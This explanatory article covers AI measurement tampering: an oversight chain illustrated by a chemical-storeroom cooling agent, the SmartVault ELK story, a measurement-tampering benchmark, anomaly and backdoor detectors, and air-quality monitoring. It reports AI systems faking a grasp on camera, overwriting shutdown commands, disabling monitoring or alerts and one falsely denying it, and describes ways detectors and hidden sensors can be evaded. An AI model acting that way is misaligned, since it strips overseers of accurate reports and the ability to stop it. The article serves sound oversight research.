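# Tampering with the oversight signal versus with the world it reports on

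## The links between an event and the decision to intervene

People who oversee an AI system rarely see its work directly. They read a report of it, such as a test result, a sensor value or a log file, and use that to decide whether to let the system continue, correct it or switch it off. In AI safety research, tampering means making such a report look better than the facts justify. Tampering has become a practical problem with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software or machines, because agents often work on the same computers, or in the same rooms, as their overseers' instruments. Environmental regulators and nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with people.

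A report can look good because the result is good, or because someone arranged what the instrument would detect, altered the instrument or its record, or influenced the person reading the report. Telling these cases apart requires identifying the stages between the event and the decision. One small example can illustrate all of them.

An AI agent controls the cooling in a storeroom of chemicals that become dangerous above 8 °C. A thermometer on the wall sends its reading to a log every minute. An operator watches the log on a screen and can stop the agent and take over by hand.

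The chain has six links. The *outcome* is the state of the world that the overseer cares about, here the temperature of the chemicals. The *scene* is the part of the world that the instrument senses, here a little air by the wall. The *instrument* is the thermometer. The *channel* is everything that carries, stores or summarises a reading before anyone sees it, including the log and any automatic alert. The *reviewer* is the person or program that reads the report and decides whether to step in, and the *intervention* is the stop. An honest agent works only on the outcome, but an agent could also avoid a stop by tampering with any later link.

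| Link | What the agent does | Where the true temperature still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cools the whole room | Everywhere |
| Scene | Cools only the air round the thermometer | On the chemicals and in the rest of the room |
| Instrument | Miscalibrates the thermometer so that it reads low | On a hand-held thermometer beside it |
| Channel | Replaces the logged value | On the thermometer's own dial |
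| Reviewer | Persuades the operator that the limit is too strict | In the log |
| Intervention | Blocks the stop command | On the screen in front of an operator who has already decided to stop |

The further down the chain the agent interferes, the closer accurate information gets to the operator. In the last two rows, the screen correctly shows 14 °C, but the operator either accepts the figure or presses a button that does nothing, so a better thermometer would not help.

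*Staging* means changing the scene so that the reading is good although the outcome is not. *Signal tampering* means altering the instrument or the channel so that the report no longer follows from the scene. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses "measurement tampering" for both. In its toy vault example, substituting an equally hard rock for the missing diamond is staging, and rewriting the measuring function is signal tampering. A milder act, which researchers call *observation interference*, is to report less information than possible, for example by logging once a day when logging every minute would have had the same effect on the room.

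A badly chosen target is a different fault. If the designers asked only for readings below 8 °C and the agent freezes the chemicals solid at −30 °C, every link has worked but the request was wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction between gaming a flawed rule and tampering with the process that applies it, though it counts false inputs to the rule as a special kind of gaming.

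### Why staging is the hard middle case

When the agent cools only the air around the thermometer to 5 °C, the thermometer measures that air accurately and the log records the reading correctly. An engineer who tests either will find nothing wrong, even though the logged temperature no longer indicates the temperature of the chemicals.

Designers can counter signal tampering by restricting what an agent can access. An agent that cools a room has no legitimate reason to open the thermometer's casing or touch the log files, so designers can lock both and treat any attempt to access them as suspicious in itself. They can't put the air around the thermometer off limits, because the agent has to cool that air to cool the room properly, even though it could also fake the reading by cooling only that air.

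Everitt and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to define tampering with the inputs to a reward rule. An agent that puts a picture in front of a camera doesn't change the camera's relation to the world, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore say that an agent tampers when it changes the relation between the features that matter for the task and the observation beyond an intended range. For the store, that is the relation between the chemicals' temperature and the reading. The range has to allow some variation, because an open door or a full shelf also shifts this relation. The definition leaves designers to judge how much to allow, which can be hard. For example, an agent that uses a vent blowing towards the thermometer may be staging the reading or may just be using the nearest vent.

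OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from AI. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The camera worked and the video was genuine. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture as visual cues, which they presented as a remedy for that particular problem. A general remedy would have needed a way to see the object that did not depend on the same line of sight.

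There is also a suspected human case involving a real thermometer. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader on Polymarket, a website for bets on real-world events, who staked $119 on the temperature in Paris passing about 18 °C on 15 April. A sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual spike, and the trader made $21,398. Euronews (2026) describes an earlier jump at the same sensor, of 4 °C in twelve minutes on 6 April. An unproven online rumour is that someone used a hair dryer. If the rumour is right, the sensor correctly measured the air around it throughout.

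### How training bears on the chain

Training can produce a cooling system that chills its thermometer and lets its chemicals warm up, even though nobody would build one on purpose.

*Reward* is a number that a training program computes as the agent works, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In the store, the designers intend to reward cold chemicals, but their program can only compute a reward for log entries below 8 °C.

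A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. In a modern system, a large neural network implements the rule, and the choice may be partly random. Training makes an action more likely if reward tended to follow it, whether or not a designer had that action in mind.

*Partial observation* means that neither the agent nor the reward program has access to the full state of the world. Each gets only some function of that state, which here is a single temperature reading from a room whose temperature varies from place to place. A room that is cold throughout and a room that is cold in one spot can give the same reading and so earn the same reward. If the reward also penalizes electricity use, cooling only that spot scores higher than cooling the whole room.

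*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model towards what human raters prefer, which helps when nobody can write down a rule for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The raters' choices train a reward predictor, which then trains the agent (DeepMind, 2017). The raters had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, so a clip they misjudge can affect the reward for a lot of behaviour that nobody reviews. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of answers.

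Under RLHF, the reward comes from the reviewer, the fifth link, so anything that improves the reviewer's impression raises the reward, whichever earlier link it works through. The robot that held its manipulator in front of the camera learned from human raters, and its training signal measured only their approval.

### Reach, reward and intent

Discussions of tampering often conflate three questions: whether a system can reach a link, whether training rewards it for doing so, and whether it intends to mislead anyone. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, draws a related distinction between incentive, capability and trigger as conditions for deception.

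Reach depends on access and skill. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research on AI "scheming", uses shutdown to illustrate the difference between capability and propensity. A system might take steps to avoid shutdown without knowing how to access the relevant commands. Another might be able to avoid shutdown when instructed to, but never try otherwise. Many laboratory results bear mainly on capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they had been told to act "at all costs". *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts an experiment whose results are harder to attribute to the instructions. Models working on maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. This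 interferes with the sixth link and doesn't require a false report.

Before any agent has misbehaved, designers can examine whether a training set-up rewards interference. A *tampering incentive* is a gain in reward or approval that an agent can get only by altering a link other than the outcome. Its size varies with circumstances. On a mild day, the cooling agent can earn full reward without tampering, and tampering saves it only some electricity. In a heatwave too severe for the cooling plant, tampering is the only way to earn any reward. Even then, a particular policy may never have discovered how to tamper, so an incentive does not show that the behaviour exists.

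Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test from Ward and colleagues that avoids claims about inner experience. Under this test, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. To apply it, we ask whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to occur regardless. In the example of the vent that blows at the thermometer, the outcome is the operator's belief that the store is cool. If the agent would have pointed the vent elsewhere when the operator was going to believe this anyway, it was using the vent to mislead. If it would still have pointed the vent the same way, because that takes the least power, the false reading was a side effect. An ordinary log records only the choice the agent made, so it can't show what the agent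 would have done otherwise.

OpenAI uses a criterion closer to what an evaluator can observe. Its 2026 safety documentation counts behavior as "oversight gaming" only if the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result should mean. OpenAI measures this reasoning only where the model writes it out, so its figure omits cases where the reasoning is unwritten.

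In two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, agents could plainly reach the oversight channel, but it is unknown whether anything in their training had rewarded tampering with it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent doing a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team after taking an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress them. Another agent removed a program's monitoring while migrating the program, to match a reference version, and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation, and the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company has not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial is the most worrying detail, but it came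 after the act and does not show why the agent removed the monitoring.

The security team stopped receiving the first agent's alerts, whatever the agent's intent. An overseer can therefore start by checking which links between the event and the decision an action affected, and leave the question of intent open. Knowing which links were affected also helps the overseer judge how far to trust a favorable reading.

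### What a second thermometer is worth

Suppose that the cooling fails on 5% of days. The thermometer reads "fine" on 95% of the days when all is well and, through ordinary error, on 10% of the days with a fault. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault after a "fine" reading is

0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0055,

or about 0.55%. Over 10,000 days that means 50 missed faults among 9,075 "fine" readings.

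If half of all faults come with a forged reading that always shows "fine", then 250 of the 500 faults pass by forgery and another 25 by ordinary error. The chance of a fault after a "fine" reading rises to 3.0%, more than five times what it was before. The result is the same whether the agent forges the reading by staging, by miscalibration or in the log.

The natural response is to add a second thermometer and trust the report only when both read "fine". In the table, the two thermometers' ordinary errors are assumed to be independent.

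| Arrangement | Missed faults in 10,000 days | Good days reported "fine" | Chance of a fault after "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer, no forgery | 50 | 9,025 | 0.55% |
| One thermometer, half of faults forged | 275 | 9,025 | 3.0% |
| Two thermometers, forgery reaches both | 252.5 | 8,574 | 2.9% |
| Two thermometers, forgery reaches only one | 27.5 | 8,574 | 0.3% |

If the same forgery reaches both instruments, the second one catches only ordinary errors, which were a small part of the problem. If the forgery reaches only one, the other still catches nine in ten forged faults. In both cases, adding the second instrument raises false alarms from 5% of good days to nearly 10%.

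Adding more thermometers that the same tamperer can reach does not help. With three, the chance of a fault rises back to 3.0%, and with ten, all of which must read "fine", it is 4.2%. Ten untampered thermometers agree on only about 60% of good days, while forged readings always agree, so perfect agreement is weak evidence of forgery.

An *independent measurement* is a second measurement of the same outcome that the overseen party cannot reach by the means that reach the first. Adding sensors helps only if it provides such a measurement. Whether a second thermometer qualifies depends on the link under attack. A thermometer at the far end of the store is unaffected by a pocket of cold air around the first one by the wall. If both thermometers write to the same log, however, the second gives no protection against an agent that can edit the log. No number of thermometers will help if the agent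 has persuaded the operator to drop the temperature limit.

In Paris, independent measurements already existed, but Polymarket was reportedly settling its bets on the airport sensor alone. Michigan Public reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. Polymarket has since switched to a device at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, so its bets still depend on a single sensor that someone could tamper with.

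## The diamond in the vault: telling a real result from a falsified measurement

Overseers who have no independent measurement may still be able to get the missing information from the AI itself. An agent that cools only the air around a thermometer may compute how warm the chemicals are getting without reporting it. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. They usually explain it with a story about a diamond.

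### The SmartVault

The story comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and many sensors and machines for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it.

The core of this AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next if the AI carried out those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model scores highest.

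Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. The video can look the same whether a sequence stops the robber, lets the robber take the diamond and puts a glass copy on the pedestal, or feeds a false picture to the screen. The glass copy is staging and the false picture is signal tampering, but the search treats both as successes.

ARC favours installing more cameras but does not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all. Christiano and colleagues also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the vault's own AI. They turn instead to the predictor, which can predict that the video will still show a diamond after the theft only if its calculation accounts for the tampering somewhere. If people could extract an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?",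 they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

### Why training on easy questions may not be enough

The obvious way to get answers is to add a second output to the predictor, called a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People can train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it still answers correctly in scenes they can't follow.

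Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If the robber has left a glass copy, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

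People draw the right conclusion about the training scenes, so the two reporters give identical answers and training doesn't favor either. If the people who wrote the training answers made a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake. If training produces a human simulator, the vault's owners are no better off, because the AI still gains by fooling them.

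The report makes this more precise with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net and runs the person's reasoning on them. Real networks are messier, but ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so one coherent counterexample was enough to reject a proposal.

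### The normal reason for a reading

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed an approach that does not use a reporter. Overseers would collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure it is really there. They would then find the explanation for why the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond in those scenes. When a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond, they would check whether the same explanation holds.

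On an ordinary day, the picture stays the same because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't move. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the picture no longer depends on light from the pedestal. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. The atoms normally stay in place because only small disturbances act on them, but here someone replaced them all with others in the same positions.

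This criterion is attractive because it covers staging, which a test of the camera would miss. The "normal reason" includes everything between the diamond and the picture, so a replica and a false video feed both depart from it, and nobody has to list the possible tricks in advance.

The general name for this approach is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it looks for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, whether or not they look odd. For example, repainting the vault green would give the predictor an unusual input, but the diamond would still appear on camera for the normal reason.

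In ARC's notation, *f*(*x*) is a number that the network computes from an input *x*, such as the predicted chance that a diamond will appear on camera. *D* is the set of trusted examples, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over them. For a new input *x\**, the detector estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the same causes that make *f* vary within *D*, and treats a large unexplained remainder as a warning.

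The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" that a computer could use. It also thought that finding explanations for a large network might be impossible even with a good definition. Experimenters have therefore used rougher substitutes.

### The vault as a computer program

Roger and colleagues, at the non-profit Redwood Research, made the story testable. Their vault is a list in a short Python program that starts with an object called a diamond in it. Code for a "protector" runs, then code for a "robber", and either can change the list or other parts of the program. The diamond counts as safe if a diamond object is still in the list at the end.

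Three measurements then report on the vault, and each can be positive even when there is no diamond. In one of the paper's examples, the protector's code falsifies all three before the robber takes the diamond.

| Measurement | How it comes out positive without a diamond | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest hardness in the vault is 5 | The vault contains a rock as hard as a diamond | Staging |
| The greatest shine in the vault is 5 | New code replaces the shine measurement and always returns 5 | Signal tampering |
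| The printed contents include "Diamond" | New code replaces the printing method and always prints "Diamond" | Signal tampering |

A designer could lock the code that measures shine and prints the contents. In this example, the printout would then show a rock, and the measurements would contradict each other. The list, like the air around the thermometer, has to stay open to honest use. In another example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, the robber takes the glass, and the diamond stays in place. The dataset also contains objects that match the diamond in shine or in printed name, so a protector could in principle satisfy all three measurements with decoys, without touching an instrument.

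### How the benchmark works

The vault is one of four datasets with the same structure. The experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers assemble a *trusted set* of simple examples in which every measurement matches the truth. This represents situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering.
2. They assemble a larger and harder *untrusted set*. If all the measurements on an example are positive and the outcome really happened, it is a *real positive*. If all the measurements are positive and the outcome did not happen, it is a *fake positive*.
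3. They train a language model to predict the measurements from the text of each example. In the vault dataset, the model reads the program without running it.
4. They turn this model into a detector using the texts, the measurements and the knowledge of which examples are trusted. The detector's training data never includes the truth about untrusted examples.
5. They use the withheld truth to test how well the detector separates real positives from fake ones.

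Roger and colleagues had in mind a developer who first trains an AI to imitate people, whose methods other people can follow, and then trains it further for reward. Behaviour from the imitation stage would supply the trusted set. After the further training, the AI's behaviour might be hard to follow and might include tampering at times nobody could identify.

The trusted set leaves out known cases of tampering because identifying them would have required a further measurement that might be open to the same tampering. This makes the task harder than ordinary fraud detection, where investigators usually have some proven frauds to learn from.

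### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each example, and a higher score means the result is more likely to be real. Roger and colleagues grade detectors by their "Real vs Fake AUROC", the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive.

Suppose three real positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake positives score 0.6 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in five of the six possible real-fake pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order.

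The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". That curve plots the share of real positives an overseer keeps against the share of fakes that slip through, at every possible cut-off score. The area under it equals the chance described above, so the grade doesn't depend on any particular cut-off.

Anyone who uses the detector has to choose a threshold. The next table shows what happens when the threshold lets through 5% of the fakes, assuming the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width.

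| AUROC | Real positives kept when 5% of fakes get through |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.93 | 67% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

In the vault's untrusted training data, a fifth of the all-positive examples are fake. With an AUROC of 0.93 and this cut-off, fakes would fall to about 2% of the examples the overseer accepts, but the overseer would also reject a third of the genuine successes.

The metric ignores examples with a negative measurement. Roger and colleagues defend this by pointing out that training pushes an agent towards results that look good. Rewarding bad code that looks good teaches the agent the wrong behavior, while refusing to reward good code that looks bad mostly teaches it to write good code that also looks good.

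### Four datasets

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Share that are fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% |
| Generated stories | The AI in a story reaches its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | The last condition on a list is true of a text | Three features of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 2% |
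| Function correctness | A short program does what its description requires | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | About 4.5% |

The researchers generated the vault programs from 29 easy and 76 hard action templates. Only the hard templates can produce tampering, and the trusted set uses only the easy ones.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote the stories. Each describes an AI's plan to earn a certain sum by a deadline. The auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews the transactions. GPT-4 predicts what each check would find and supplies the "truth" about whether the money is in the account. To make the task harder, in some stories the AI earns real money by hacking, and in others outsiders try to make a success look like a failure.

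The text dataset's creators describe it as very artificial. Each example contains a passage and a list of conditions, and each condition that holds triggers a change to the passage. If the last condition holds, the rewritten passage should gain expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. Three measurements check for positive emotion, predictions and film references. Other conditions on the list can trigger similar changes, so all three measurements can come out positive even when the last condition is false.

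Function correctness is the closest of the four to ordinary work. In one fake positive, a function that is supposed to add two numbers instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Some real coding agents alter tests, but here the tests are unaltered and accurate about the cases they cover. That makes this example more like staging, or like a mistake that the tests missed.

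### Looking for tampering inside the model

For some of these datasets, asking a capable chatbot would give the right answer, and Roger and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to get the correct answers for the stories. They did not expect this to work in the cases that worried them most, because models learn to answer questions largely from human writing, which contains no answers that required superhuman understanding. If only a superhuman observer could tell that the diamond was missing, a model asked about it might well act as a human simulator, giving the answer a person would give.

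They worked instead with the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers a network produces at each stage of processing a text. A *probe* is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged.

**Probing for evidence of tampering** relies on failed attempts. If two measurements show a diamond and the third does not, someone has probably interfered. The researchers train a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, and hope it will also detect tampering that succeeded on all three measurements.

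The **dirtiness probe** learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group contains both real and fake results, which makes many of its labels misleading for detecting fakes. The method works only if the fakes differ more from the trusted positives than the untrusted real results do.

**Probing after concept erasure** is meant to keep a probe from merely learning whether all the measurements are positive. The researchers average the internal states for untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, subtract the average for the other untrusted examples, and remove the resulting direction from every internal state. They then train a probe on the trusted set to predict whether the measurements are all positive, hoping that it will have to use the outcome itself.

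**Exclusion fine-tuning** changes the network as well. The model has one output for each measurement and another for whether they are all positive. The researchers stop training this combined output on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive, since those may be fake. They continue to train the separate outputs on the untrusted data. Ideally, the combined output comes to depend on the network's estimate of the outcome and not on its estimates of the tricks.

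For comparison, the researchers also trained simple baselines. One learned from the trusted set alone, and another learned to predict the measurements on all the data, in case it was less confident about fakes. To find an upper limit on performance, they trained a probe on the ground truth, which they had withheld from every other method.

### The results in 2023

On the vault, all four techniques beat the baselines. The probe for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper's results section places the techniques well short of the ceiling, while its summary table and discussion describe them as close to it. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the best probe is at most 0.07 below the ceiling. That gap is small in AUROC, but an overseer using the probe could still lose a large share of the real successes.

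The researchers also showed that they could choose a cut-off on the vault without knowing which examples were real. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the positive examples and treated the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They warned that real data might not divide so neatly.

Two further experiments make it less clear what the detectors had learned. Exclusion fine-tuning scored about the same, 0.90, when the researchers left out a part essential to their explanation of why it should work. Detection scores also stayed much the same when they replaced the Python keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. This suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs and little on what they had learned about code.

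Results on the stories were weaker. No technique came close to the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. The probe for evidence of tampering did best, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure. Exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines failed, and some of them scored well below 0.5, so they rated fake successes above real ones.

A variant of the stories exposed a weakness in the best technique. The researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would agree and whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe could then learn to predict whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether tampering had happened. These predictions differ in the cases that matter, when tampering succeeds and the auditor finds no evidence of it. Retraining the whole model, instead of only a probe, brought some versions back up to between 0.9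 and 0.95.

On text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines. One reason is that the model predicted the measurements poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests. A more basic reason is that an honest programmer's faulty function often passes some tests and fails others, so a probe that treats disagreement between tests as a sign of tampering learns the wrong thing.

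These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small even for 2023, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). The lasting result is that probing for evidence of tampering worked when a botched attempt left a contradiction that honest behaviour would rarely produce.

### When failed attempts are rare or look different

That condition may not hold in the situation the benchmark imitates. An agent trained for reward gets less reward whenever its measurements contradict each other, so it should produce fewer botched tampering attempts as training goes on, and the probe will have less to learn from. Roger and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that people write examples of partial tampering, or that developers train a separate copy of the model with a smaller penalty for contradictions and run it somewhere safe.

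The probe also works only if successful tampering resembles the failed kind, which might not hold. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had already described an AI that commits itself in advance to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Changing one action would then stop the AI, so there would be no clumsy version of its plan to observe. The example is extreme, but any plan whose steps depend closely on one another would share the problem to some degree.

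Tampering by others causes a different difficulty. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, there is plenty of evidence of tampering even though the diamond is safe. A probe that reacts to such evidence would lower the AI's score for defending the cameras.

The method in *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* needs several measurements that are reliable unless someone interferes with them. A critic commenting on LessWrong doubted that anyone could construct these for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. The objection is strong for work such as research, whose value may take years to become clear. Roger and colleagues concede much of this and claim only that the method would help with concrete, short-term outcomes. Their example is a power plant whose operator might buy in electricity or hack the meters instead of generating power.

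### Checks that the AI can reach

The simplest response to doubts about a detector is to check directly. Overseers could install sensors that were not included in the predictor's training, or run an experiment after the event. ARC examined both ideas and found ways each could fail.

Hidden sensors help only as long as the AI doesn't know about them. It might notice them, or guess where they are from what it has learned about its overseers. The reporter may then become a better human simulator that predicts every sensor's readings and gives the answer a person would reach from all of them.

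The AI may have interfered with the instruments that record an experiment's result or the machines that carry it out. If the overseers ask an AI to design the experiment, the experiment could itself do the tampering. It might break a working camera, which the AI could then present as proof that something was already wrong. If a procedure can produce alarming evidence in a vault where nothing was wrong, the overseers can't use it to identify a vault that has been tampered with.

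One possible remedy is to count steps, since revealing tampering that has already happened should take fewer steps than faking evidence of it. In ARC's counterexample, an AI can spend 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps would then take only 10 to undo, and a search for short, revealing sequences of actions would find them. But tampering that took 3,100 steps would take 300 to undo, which is more than the 200 needed to fake evidence of tampering in an untouched vault. The heavily tampered vault would therefore look cleaner than the untouched one.

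The Alignment Research Center claimed only that these failures were possible and did not estimate how likely they were. An unannounced inspection with separate equipment may work well against present-day agents, but the counterexamples rule out a guarantee that it will always work.

### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

A deeper problem with mechanistic anomaly detection is that it assumes some practical calculation can reveal when a reading came about in a different way. An old test for prime numbers shows how that assumption might fail.

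Fermat's test checks whether a whole number *n* is prime by choosing a number *a* that shares no factor with *n*, raising it to the power *n* − 1, and dividing by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always 1. For most other numbers, some choices of *a* leave a different remainder, which shows that *n* is not prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, leaves a remainder of 1 for every permitted *a*, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its three prime factors. Mathematicians call non-primes with this property Carmichael numbers.

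Suppose an AI has learned Fermat's test as its only notion of a prime, and searches for a prime with some rare property. It may return a Carmichael number, and no step in its calculation will distinguish that number from a real prime. Similarly, a predictor might contain a calculation that yields "diamond on camera" for both real and staged scenes without distinguishing them. Better probes would not help, because the network would not contain any information about whether a scene was staged.

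Mathematicians eventually found fast primality tests that Carmichael numbers can't pass, although there was no obvious way to derive them from Fermat's test. But nobody has shown that a fast test must exist whenever two mechanisms differ. The vault version of the problem would require a strange kind of AI, one that could fake a scene skilfully without representing anywhere that the scene was fake. That seems unlikely for an agent that plans its tampering step by step, but it is easier to imagine in a system that tries huge numbers of plans and keeps whichever one gives the best picture.

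### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most later experiments have tested mechanistic anomaly detection on odd behaviour that researchers planted. A common choice is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour trained into a network to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test case because they are easy to make and leave no doubt about which mechanism is at work. But they are a substitute for falsified measurements, and a method that detects one may not detect the other.

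Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) got mixed results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a question contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned only from easy questions with correct answers, and then had to detect when the models were following the faulty rule on hard questions.

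On arithmetic, the average AUROC across detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, depending on the task and the model. On Llama, it was 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.49 for city populations, about what guessing would give. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the test, with one name for each mode, had been too easy, because a detector could succeed by noticing which name was present. When they used 16 names for each mode, scores fell on many of the tasks, which suggests that detectors that seem to identify a mechanism may only be recognizing a label.

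In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its error on each input changes. They avoid using internal states because an attacker can disguise them. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a weight change that harms performance on one tends to harm performance on the other. An input is suspect if its errors do not rise and fall with those of the trusted examples.

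This method detected several kinds of backdoor in language models with an AUROC above 0.98, including in models built to disguise their internal states. On backdoors in image models, it averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Keenan and colleagues think it succeeds because a backdoor must not disturb the network's normal work, and so tends to depend on weights that the normal work hardly uses. A model that predicts camera images might not have this separation. It could use the same knowledge of light and lenses for a diamond and for a glass copy, which would make staging harder to detect than a backdoor.

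Lie detectors, which are meant to detect when a model states something it represents as false, have run into similar trouble. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described earlier results as discouraging, partly because detectors that learned to recognise some kinds of lie failed on others.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) introduces a method that learns several concepts at once and can be used to detect falsified measurements. The concepts must all fit the trusted examples but give different answers on some new ones. In the vault, "there is a diamond" and "the measurements are positive" fit the trusted programs equally well, and the method tries to learn them as separate concepts instead of keeping whichever it finds first. It performed competitively on the 2023 benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted set. It therefore doesn't need the contradictory readings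 that an agent would learn to avoid. However, the benchmark's examples are fixed in advance, so it doesn't test the method against an agent trying to get past the detector.

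## Air-quality stations: altered air, altered reports and behaviour timed to the measurement

Government air monitoring provides some field data on what an overseen party does once a detector is in place, which a benchmark made of fixed examples can't show. Since 2012, China has closed off several ways for a city to report cleaner air than it had. Throughout that period, researchers could compare the stations' readings with those from satellites, which city officials couldn't tamper with.

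China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and good results help them win promotion. They are also responsible for economic growth, and cleaning the air can mean slowing down the factories that growth depends on.

### Taking the reports out of local hands

Before automation, a city's environmental bureau collected the readings from its own stations and sent them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. The bureau could tamper with this reporting channel, without anyone going near a station, by leaving out the worst hours or days or by writing down a lower number.

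Once automated, the stations sent their readings to the central government in real time. The readings now also appear hourly on public websites and phone apps, and software raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent. The first 74 cities had to connect their stations by 1 January 2013, and another 116 by 1 January 2014.

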